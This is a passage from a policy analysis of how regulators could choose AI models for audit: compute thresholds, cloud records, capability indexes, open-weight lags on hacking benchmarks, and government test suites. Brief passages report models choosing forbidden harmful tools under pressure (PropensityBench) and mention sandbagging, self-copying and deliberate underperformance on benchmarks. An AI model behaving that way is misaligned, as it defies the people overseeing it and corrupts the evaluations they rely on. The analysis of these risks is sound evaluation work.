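Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look. It is easy to calculate, available before training, and possible for outsiders to verify. It is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute without finding better methods gets a worse model. Benchmarks are easier to game because a developer can deliberately do badly on them.

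Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold mostly exempts companies that could not afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70 million at 10²⁶. These figures assume an optimistic rental price and exclude staff and earlier experiments. The computing power a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. If that continues, the $7 million run would cost about $1 million by 2030.

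Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, make much the same argument and conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger scrutiny rather than determine whether a model is dangerous. Heim is an author of both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

Both papers acknowledge that compute is a crude measure of danger. More compute tends to make a model's predictions more accurate, models with more accurate predictions tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Each link is imperfect, so the errors accumulate. If each had a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8³) under simple assumptions. The 0.8 figure is invented, since nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk.

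Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that the link between training compute and risk is too weak to support a law. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who headed the company's research lab. Cohere points out that cleaner data, better post-training and new model designs can all raise capability without more compute, and that models have become worse at some tasks as their compute increased. Risk also depends on how people use a model and how much its developer has worked on safety. Cohere worries that companies will game the thresholds while regulators neglect the harm that smaller models already do.

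Cohere's best-known example is that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The example overstates the problem with compute thresholds, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used an estimated 5 times as much compute, though it has about 22 times as many parameters. A fivefold difference is still enough to put the better model below a threshold and the worse one above it.

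Bommasani and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They advise against using compute alone, and say that if governments use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in late 2024. The experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that they should not be the only way to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

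The main reply to critics of compute thresholds is that small companies would be worse off without them. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in Transformer, argues that regulators would then have to require expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which large companies could afford but many startups couldn't. The article recommends testing only models above a compute threshold, and restricting only those that turn out to be dangerous.

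This is a good argument against making every company run the full set of tests, but a weaker one for ignoring every model below the threshold, because a regulator could run a much cheaper check on those models. Under the proposal, a dangerous model below the threshold would never undergo the full tests, and the number of such models has probably grown since 2024.

### Why a given amount of compute now buys more capability

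Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. The lower estimates mostly track the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy. Higher ones can come from finding the model that matches an older model's benchmark scores with the least training compute, which also counts gains from better data and post-training. The shortage of published compute figures makes all of these estimates less reliable.

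The range greatly affects how long a regulator can rely on a compute threshold. Suppose auditors find a dangerous capability in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold a year, developers will be able to reproduce the capability without crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years. If it improves sixtyfold a year, they will be able to do so in less than seven months.

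Post-training has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with almost 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They still expected pre-training to remain decisive and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

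Since then, the model with more training compute has not always been the better one. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, but was more capable. xAI's Grok 4 learned from more pre-training data than any model before it, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. These cases show that training compute is a poor way to rank models near the frontier. Heim and Koessler may still be right about skipping generations, because neither case shows that a model can match the leaders with a hundredth of their compute.

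Developers can also use more compute when a model answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, and they often do better on hard problems when they have more time. Training records don't include this compute, so a user with a large budget could get more out of a model than a regulator would expect from those records.

Distillation is harder still to account for. A developer trains a smaller model on answers or worked solutions produced by a strong model, and the smaller model acquires some of the strong model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but a developer that buys the answers from another company may not know how much compute went into them. It is also unclear whether the count should include some of the compute that trained the strong model. Bommasani and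 colleagues list distillation among the practices that make compute accounting complex. A regulator that screens by compute is therefore most likely to miss models distilled from ones it has already flagged.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialised biology models. Heim and Koessler say these models usually need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters much more. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such models at all. A threshold low enough to catch them would also apply to a great many developers.

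### How many models cross the thresholds

Published counts of high-compute models are out of date. Epoch's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP stops in mid-2025, and only two of its numerical estimates exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, one for Grok-3 and a speculative one for Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 is a third model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Forecasts suggest that the true numbers are now much higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If investment grows slower or faster than expected, the 2027 figure could be as low as 10 or as high as 80. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens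 of models would probably cross that threshold in the coming months.

Even these forecasts leave out some models. Epoch counts only models that the public knows about, so it misses those that companies keep for internal use, and it treats all versions built on one pre-training run as a single model. It also excludes models that are not influential or advanced enough to be notable. In May 2025, it thought that at least 324 models had been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

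If the EU's evaluation unit kept its 36 staff until the end of 2028, it would have 3 to 8 models per person. The obvious response is to raise the threshold, which France and Germany have requested to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support revising it. The Commission can change the threshold by itself, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

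Heim and Koessler write that regulators could raise the compute threshold once they have established that models at a certain level are harmless, or to keep their workload manageable, but should lower it if efficiency gains let smaller models do dangerous things. In 2024, the EU's threshold covered models at the frontier, while the American one covered only models beyond it. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as the EU's threshold and 5 times as much as California's, so both thresholds are now well below the largest known training runs. This leaves a margin of safety in case smaller, more efficient models become dangerous, and raising the thresholds would reduce it.

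A regulator could avoid some of this conflict by using more than one threshold. It could require a short declaration from every developer above a low threshold, so that it at least knows the models exist, then use compute and other signs to choose which models to test. A declaration takes a developer little work, and a long list is manageable if the regulator doesn't have to examine every model on it.

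### Company size

Thresholds based on company size apply to the developer rather than the model. A regulator can check revenue in a company's accounts, and the thresholds don't need updating whenever researchers find a more efficient way to train. They also protect small businesses, which is why they are common in other areas of law.

Company size is a poor sign of danger. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size because small organisations can build powerful models. They cite DeepSeek as an example and add that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. A size test can also include large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI.

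California avoids the second problem by applying its revenue test only to developers that have already crossed 10²⁶ operations. The first problem remains, because a startup can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything, and California would then put it in the tier with lighter duties. The previous year's revenue also understates the current size of a fast-growing company. Combining the two tests makes sense for deciding which developers can afford heavy paperwork, but a regulator looking for dangerous models should not drop a developer from its list for having low revenue.

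An earlier Californian bill, vetoed by the governor in September 2024, used training cost instead of company revenue. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. This test would cover a startup without revenue but would still miss DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute was far below the operations limit.

### Cloud and chip records

All these thresholds depend on developers declaring their models. A regulator could notice developers that haven't done so by looking at who is using the chips. The 2023 executive order required reports on large computing clusters as well as on models, and Heim has proposed making large cloud providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do.

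Usage records give an upper limit on what a customer could have trained. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. A customer that rents 500 of them for six months can execute at most about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, so it cannot have crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ on those chips. In the same period, 2,000 chips could execute at most about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or just over 10²⁵ at 40% of top speed. The regulator would then have reason to ask what the customer was doing, but the record would not prove that it trained a model. The customer may have been running a model for its users or simulating the weather.

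A regulator with access to the records of a few compute providers could see a large part of the market. Epoch estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The regulator would still miss a customer that split its training between several providers, unless it could match their records, and it would have trouble getting records from other countries.

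Large developers are harder to monitor in this way because they have so much compute. Epoch puts the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips. If all of them worked on one training run at 40% of top speed, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten hours and 10²⁶ in about four days. Someone looking at monthly totals or the building's electricity use would not notice a run of that size among the chips' other work. A regulator would need detailed logs from the company to find one.

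Outside estimates of companies' total compute are improving. They can show that a company has enough chips for a much larger training run than it has announced, but not whether it has carried one out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and running their models. Much of the world's computing capacity is outside these companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

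Transformer's 2024 article considers secret training runs very unlikely, since a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. That is plausible for frontier runs, but a run just above 10²⁵ FLOP costs a few million dollars by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and a developer might fail to declare it through carelessness or ignorance of the rule. Cloud records are best suited to finding developers like these, which rent their chips and which the regulator does not yet know about.

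## Public benchmark scores combined into an index

Unlike training compute, which measures what went into a model, benchmark scores measure the resulting model's performance, and thousands of them are public. They are hard to compare because most models have been tested on only a few of the available benchmarks, and 80% on an easy benchmark may be less impressive than 20% on a hard one. A capability index addresses much of this problem by estimating one score per model from its results on many benchmarks.

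Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the index's method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

### How Epoch AI fits the index

Ho and colleagues assume that every model has a single level of capability and every benchmark a single level of difficulty, both on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

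expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each benchmark has its own slope. If its tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a slightly better model can go from failing most of them to passing most of them.

For a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, the formula gives these scores:

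| Model's capability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 130 | 12% |
| 140 | 27% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 73% |
| 170 | 88% |
| 190 | 98% |

Going from 150 to 160 adds 23 percentage points to the score. Going from 190 to 200 adds only one.

Software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts from a guess and adjusts the numbers until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty that discourages extreme estimates. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings. From these, the software estimated 255 numbers (a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark). This takes a few seconds.

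The missing scores matter less than one might expect because many models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose model A has taken only benchmark P, the one in the table, and scored 50%, which puts it at 150. Model C has taken only a harder benchmark, Q, which also has a slope of 0.1, and scored 50%. Model B has taken both, scoring 73% on P and 27% on Q. B's score on P puts it at 160, and its score on Q puts Q's difficulty ten points higher, at 170. Since C scored 50% on Q, C is also at 170, twenty points ahead of A, although A and C have never taken the same benchmark. In practice the slopes are unknown as well, and B might be unusually good at P, so the software needs many overlapping scores. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

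The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI converts these figures to larger numbers for its published index.

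A score of 155 is therefore not enough to show whether a model is dangerous. But if auditors find a dangerous capability in a model that scores 155, every other model near or above that score is a reasonable candidate for an audit.

Such a screen can catch models that a compute threshold misses. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and Grok 4 scores 147.4. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, six months after Grok 4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that Grok 4 took 86 times as much. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken more than eight times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

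### From general capability to a specific danger

An index like this works only if models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on the others. On the whole they do, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values account for 81% of the variation in models' scores on average. But the software had already used those scores in the fit, so predicting something new is a harder test. METR measures models' time horizons, meaning how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a person would need for it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to link the index to time horizons and the rest to check the link. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is some evidence that a general score carries information about danger, because a model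 that attacks a network by itself has to keep working for hours, although long tasks aren't necessarily dangerous.

The 85% figure probably makes the index look better at screening than it is. METR's models span several years of progress, and almost any measure can separate old models from new ones, whereas a regulator mostly has to choose between models of similar capability. Suppose capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and the index accounts for 85% of the variation in some dangerous skill. Among the leading models, capability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. If the prediction errors stay the same size, the index accounts for only about a third of the variation in that skill among them.

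Developers also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. They also cite an analysis of much the same data in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The first roughly matched the general score, and the second was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics. Hacking involves a lot of coding, so a regulator that looked only at the general score would probably underestimate the hacking skill of models like Claude.

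Even a very unusual strength in one area barely changes a model's general score. Suppose a model takes ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, and scores 95% on the one that tests hacking and 50% on the other nine. Its estimated capability would be 179 based on the hacking benchmark alone. The best fit to all ten results is 151.8, the capability at which the expected score equals the model's average of 54.5%. A regulator that audited only models above 155 would not audit this one. Specialised biology models are an even harder case, because many of them can't take language benchmarks and so have no score.

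Epoch AI therefore fits a separate index for hacking. The version in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. In CyberGym, for example, the model gets a description of a real past flaw and must write code that uses it to crash the program. The index is much less informative about how well models find flaws, because Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for that skill on which models still had room to improve.

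A model can be strong at some hacking tasks and weaker at others. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model good enough at hacking that it decided to hold back the parameters for two weeks of further safety work. The CyberGym result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI suspected two months earlier that the leading models had more or less reached the top of that benchmark.

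A different worry is that general scores mostly measure a model's size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Kearns applied standard methods that psychologists use to estimate the abilities behind people's test scores, and found one dominant factor that appeared to stand in for the number of parameters. Kearns proposed a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several separate capabilities, and those capabilities, together with measurement error, determine the scores. It predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than an existing method that extracts capabilities without allowing for measurement error.

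If Kearns is right about the dominant factor, a general index and a compute record will often be wrong about the same models, so the regulator gains less from having both. The comparison between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 suggests that the index and the compute record share fewer errors near the frontier, where developers' methods differ more.

General scores are a much worse guide to propensity. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated tools for work in hacking, biology, chemistry and self-copying. Either a safe tool or a harmful one could complete each task, and the instructions warned the model against the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors while the pressure on the model increased, for example through a deadline or a shortage of resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on a measure of how often models chose the harmful tool, while o3 scored lowest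 of the four models the paper highlights. The two models are less than a point apart on Epoch AI's general index. Sehwag and colleagues concluded that this tendency was "largely decoupled" from general capability.

The same experiment shows how easily propensity scores change. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 16% to 59% when the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same. A regulator could use a capability index to choose models for an audit, but the auditors would have to measure propensity themselves.

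### How far other developers are behind

When auditors find a dangerous capability in a leading model, the regulator needs to know how soon other developers will have it. Researchers can use an index to estimate this delay in months. They take a trailing model's score, find when a leading model first reached it, and subtract that date from the trailing model's release date. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5 came close to that score in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November with 153.5, so the estimated delay for Kimi K2.6 is about five months.

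The leading companies are much closer together than that. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If one of these companies develops a dangerous capability, a regulator should assume the others already have it or soon will.

Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters stay with the developer. Epoch AI made one estimate using its general index in October 2025, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used the hacking index. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI instead gave its own hacking tests to open and closed models. It matched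 each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates.

| Published | Evidence | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

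Epoch AI's hacking index and AISI's tests give similar results, but they are not independent. In June 2026, the index included AISI's short tasks as four separate benchmarks, one for each difficulty level, as well as two of AISI's simulated networks. A flaw in AISI's tests would therefore affect both estimates.

It is not clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On Epoch AI's general index it grew from three months to four, a change well within the error of such estimates. AISI found that it shrank from between six and ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. All of these figures are based on the public release dates of closed models, so open-weight models are probably further behind what companies have in-house.

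AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A regulator could use the lag as a rough forecast. If auditors find a dangerous capability in a newly released closed model in January, a lag of four to seven months means an open-weight model may have it between May and August. The forecast is least reliable after a sudden advance. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking skill that closed models made in April 2026.

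The gap in ability can also be wide even when the lag is only a few months. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could write exploits. It scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 was still better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

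#### A test without a gap

In November 2026, the Israeli security firm A Security published test results in which two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, did not lag behind five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm built new web applications with realistic defences and planted 14 flaws in each, so no model could have trained on them. Every model ran the same four-agent system and worked through the same 100 leads three times. DeepSeek found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once. The best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also averaged 86%.

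This is good evidence that open-weight models can now do a useful part of a hacker's work as well as some commercial ones, but poor evidence that they have caught up with the frontier. With 14 flaws in each application, the difference between 93% and 86% is about one flaw per application, and a much stronger model could not have scored much higher. The agents also began with leads to follow, so the test left out some of the searching a real attacker has to do. No Anthropic model was tested, and one of the closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was well short of the frontier. It failed every time on a hardened network that GPT-6 Astra broke into in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

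The gap reappears on harder tasks. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, had a DeepSeek model and OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak attack two simulated company networks. Overall, the OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the goals and the DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's Romanian article *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which required getting through one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and the DeepSeek model 21. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model but was still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

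A regulator estimating the lag for a severe danger should therefore give more weight to long, difficult tests, even though there are fewer of them. It should also consider cost, which the lags don't reflect. In AISI's tests, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. Extra attempts help if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

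#### Noticing a sudden acceleration

Any forecast based on a lag assumes that progress continues at roughly its usual pace. Ho and colleagues tested whether an index could reveal a sudden acceleration. When they simulated capabilities starting to improve twice as fast, their method detected the change within two to three months under realistic conditions. But it also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulations without one.

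On real data, the method detected that progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set, so it would not have triggered an alarm. They recommend using the method only to decide what to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

### Problems with the underlying scores

**Saturation.** Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, its scores no longer distinguish them. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview looked similar partly because both were near the top of the early hacking benchmarks, and newer, harder ones then separated them. An index helps because it can include harder benchmarks as they appear, but these can be too hard at first. When almost every model fails a benchmark, the scores all lie on the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve, and Ho and colleagues think the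 fit then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. The index's estimates are therefore least certain for the newest and most capable models, which are the ones a regulator most wants to understand.

**Training on test problems.** A model that has seen a benchmark's questions during training can score well by remembering the answers. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate capability scale from 4,605 public scores to study AI prices. The scale used ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Zhu could check nine of them for score patterns that differed between older and newer models, and six showed patterns consistent with training on the questions. These patterns don't prove that any developer did this.

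Removing the six suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between models much more. Under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments, the part of the price change that came from rising capability fell by about half.

This is fairly reassuring about lags measured in months, since they depend only on which model reached a score first. Gaps measured in points are less trustworthy. The correlation is near-perfect across hundreds of models, but many of those are far apart, so a few models at the top could still change order. Open-weight models would also appear closer to the frontier than they are if their developers trained on public test questions more than closed developers did. AISI's own tasks and A Security's newly generated applications provide some protection against this.

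Some benchmarks include tasks that no model could complete. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 real software flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack that the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as full marks. A model that exploits half of the flaws reaches 77% of this estimated maximum, so a regulator who relied on the raw score would underestimate how close the model is to the limit. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch AI had rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed in its latest reviews, and had too little information to judge another four.

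**Test software.** A model's score can also depend on the software that passes it the tasks and manages its memory. When OpenAI changed the setup of one of its hacking benchmarks, Epoch AI kept the earlier and later results separate. Suppose a model scores 60% with standard software and 90% with software designed for it, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. Those scores correspond to capabilities 18 points apart, more than twice the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces such effects, but many of the scores Epoch AI collects come from outside sources that do not use the same software for every model.

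The standard score is better for comparing developers because every model is tested under the same conditions. A regulator judging danger should give more weight to the higher score, since attackers will use whatever software works best.

**Measurement error.** Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0, with a confidence interval of 146.4 to 157.6, and GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with an interval of 155.4 to 165.8. For most recent models, the interval extends six to nine points above the score and about three points below. Because the intervals are so similar, much of the uncertainty is probably about how far the top of the scale should stretch, which moves all the leading models together without changing their order. But a small error in one model's score can change its lag a lot. If Kimi K2.6's true score were 149.9, which is well within its interval, instead of 151.6, GPT-5 would already have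 matched it in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 would be more than eight months behind instead of five. A regulator shouldn't read much into a change of one or two months in the lag, or choose which of two models to audit based on a difference of two or three points.

**Missing models and self-reported scores.** Zhu found posted prices for 3,208 models that companies sell access to, but only 500 of them, about one in six, had benchmark scores. Some of the rest are probably minor variants of well-known models, but others may be obscure products that a regulator knows nothing about. Developers reported 26% of the scores themselves, and 40% of those on the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's scale. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could publish fewer scores.

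## The same tests run on many models

Public scores come from many testers using different software, and developers decide which of their own results to publish. A public body can avoid both problems by running one set of tests on every model itself. The British institute AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have both done this. AISI tested more than 30 frontier models between November 2023 and late 2025. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI is part of.

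### How to build a common test

Testers first choose tasks, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several kinds. Sets of questions that software can mark are easy to run on every new model. Long-form tasks, such as writing complete instructions for a laboratory procedure, are closer to what a user would want. In agent tasks, the model works by itself in a simulated environment, such as a company's network. Uplift studies compare how well people do with and without a model's help, and they are slower because they need human participants. They have no settled method yet, and NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), was open for public comment that November.

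The testers then set the tools and the amount of work each model may do. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), most agent tasks used the same simple software, which lets a model run commands and read the results. On a set of hacking challenges, each model could use up to one million weighted tokens per task. Each output token counts as 1 and each new input token as 0.23, and the model uses another 0.02 each time it reads any token. For example, an agent that writes 200,000 tokens, takes in 400,000 new ones and reads 20 million in total, including rereading its history, uses 692,000 weighted tokens.

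Testing models under identical conditions is not always fair. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and the scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. If a tester uses one prompt for every model, the scores may partly reflect how well that prompt suits each developer's model.

The number of attempts matters too. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model and reports the average success rate, but an attacker who can keep trying cares more about whether the model ever succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each one has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

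Repeating the same tasks reveals little about how a model would do on others. AISI therefore calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. With 50 tasks and a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is 5.7 points, and halving it would take 200 tasks.

CAISI tested versions of the leading American models with their filters off, so that these would not lower the scores, but it did not remove the refusals the models had learned in training. It ran the open-weight models on its own servers and checked its setup by reproducing two of the scores that Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2.

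A human baseline lets readers compare a model's score with that of experts. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models later scored about 61% in biology, which is 60% higher than the expert average. This shows that the best models answer these biology questions better than the average specialist, but it doesn't show what score would make a model dangerous.

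Testers also have to check the grading of long-form tasks. AISI uses AI models to grade laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. Its staff then had some of the instructions carried out in a real laboratory to check the grades. For agent tasks, the researcher Sayash Kapoor has pointed out that earlier methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missed errors along the way, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

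### Trend lines without names

AISI's December 2025 report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025 across six domains: hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society. The loss of control domain includes a model's ability to copy itself and to sandbag.

In most of the main figures, AISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws a line that steps up whenever a model beats all earlier ones. In chemistry and biology, the scores are relative to the human baseline. For hacking, AISI sorts tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need, from none to more than ten years. For autonomy, it groups software tasks by how long experts thought a person would take.

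Two features of this design affect the slope of the line. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date. This makes older models look better than they were at the time, so real progress may have been faster than the line shows. Recording only the best score so far has the opposite effect, because luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. If ten models are equally capable and each score has an independent random error of 3 points, the top score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The effect on AISI's figures is probably smaller, because all the models take the same tasks and so share part of the error.

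AISI does not name the models or their developers, explaining that it wants to show broad trends rather than compare companies. It also withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had mostly shared its results within government and with AI companies before this report, and it decided to publish because it thought the public needed reliable data on such rapid change. It plans regular editions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that the results inform policy and that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen safeguards and decide what to release.

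AISI probably also pools results so that it can publish something without risking its access to unreleased models. A company that expected a bad headline might refuse to let AISI test them.

A pooled trend line helps a regulator plan. If the best score on expert-level hacking tasks rises above zero, as it did in 2025, the regulator knows that the capability exists and that other developers will probably reach it within months. It can then start writing harder tests and recruiting specialists.

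But the line doesn't show which developers to audit. If the best score among five developers rises from 40% to 60%, the line looks the same whether one developer reached 60% or all five did, although the regulator would need one audit in the first case and five in the second. The line also leaves out models that score below it, including any that would have set off an alarm a year earlier.

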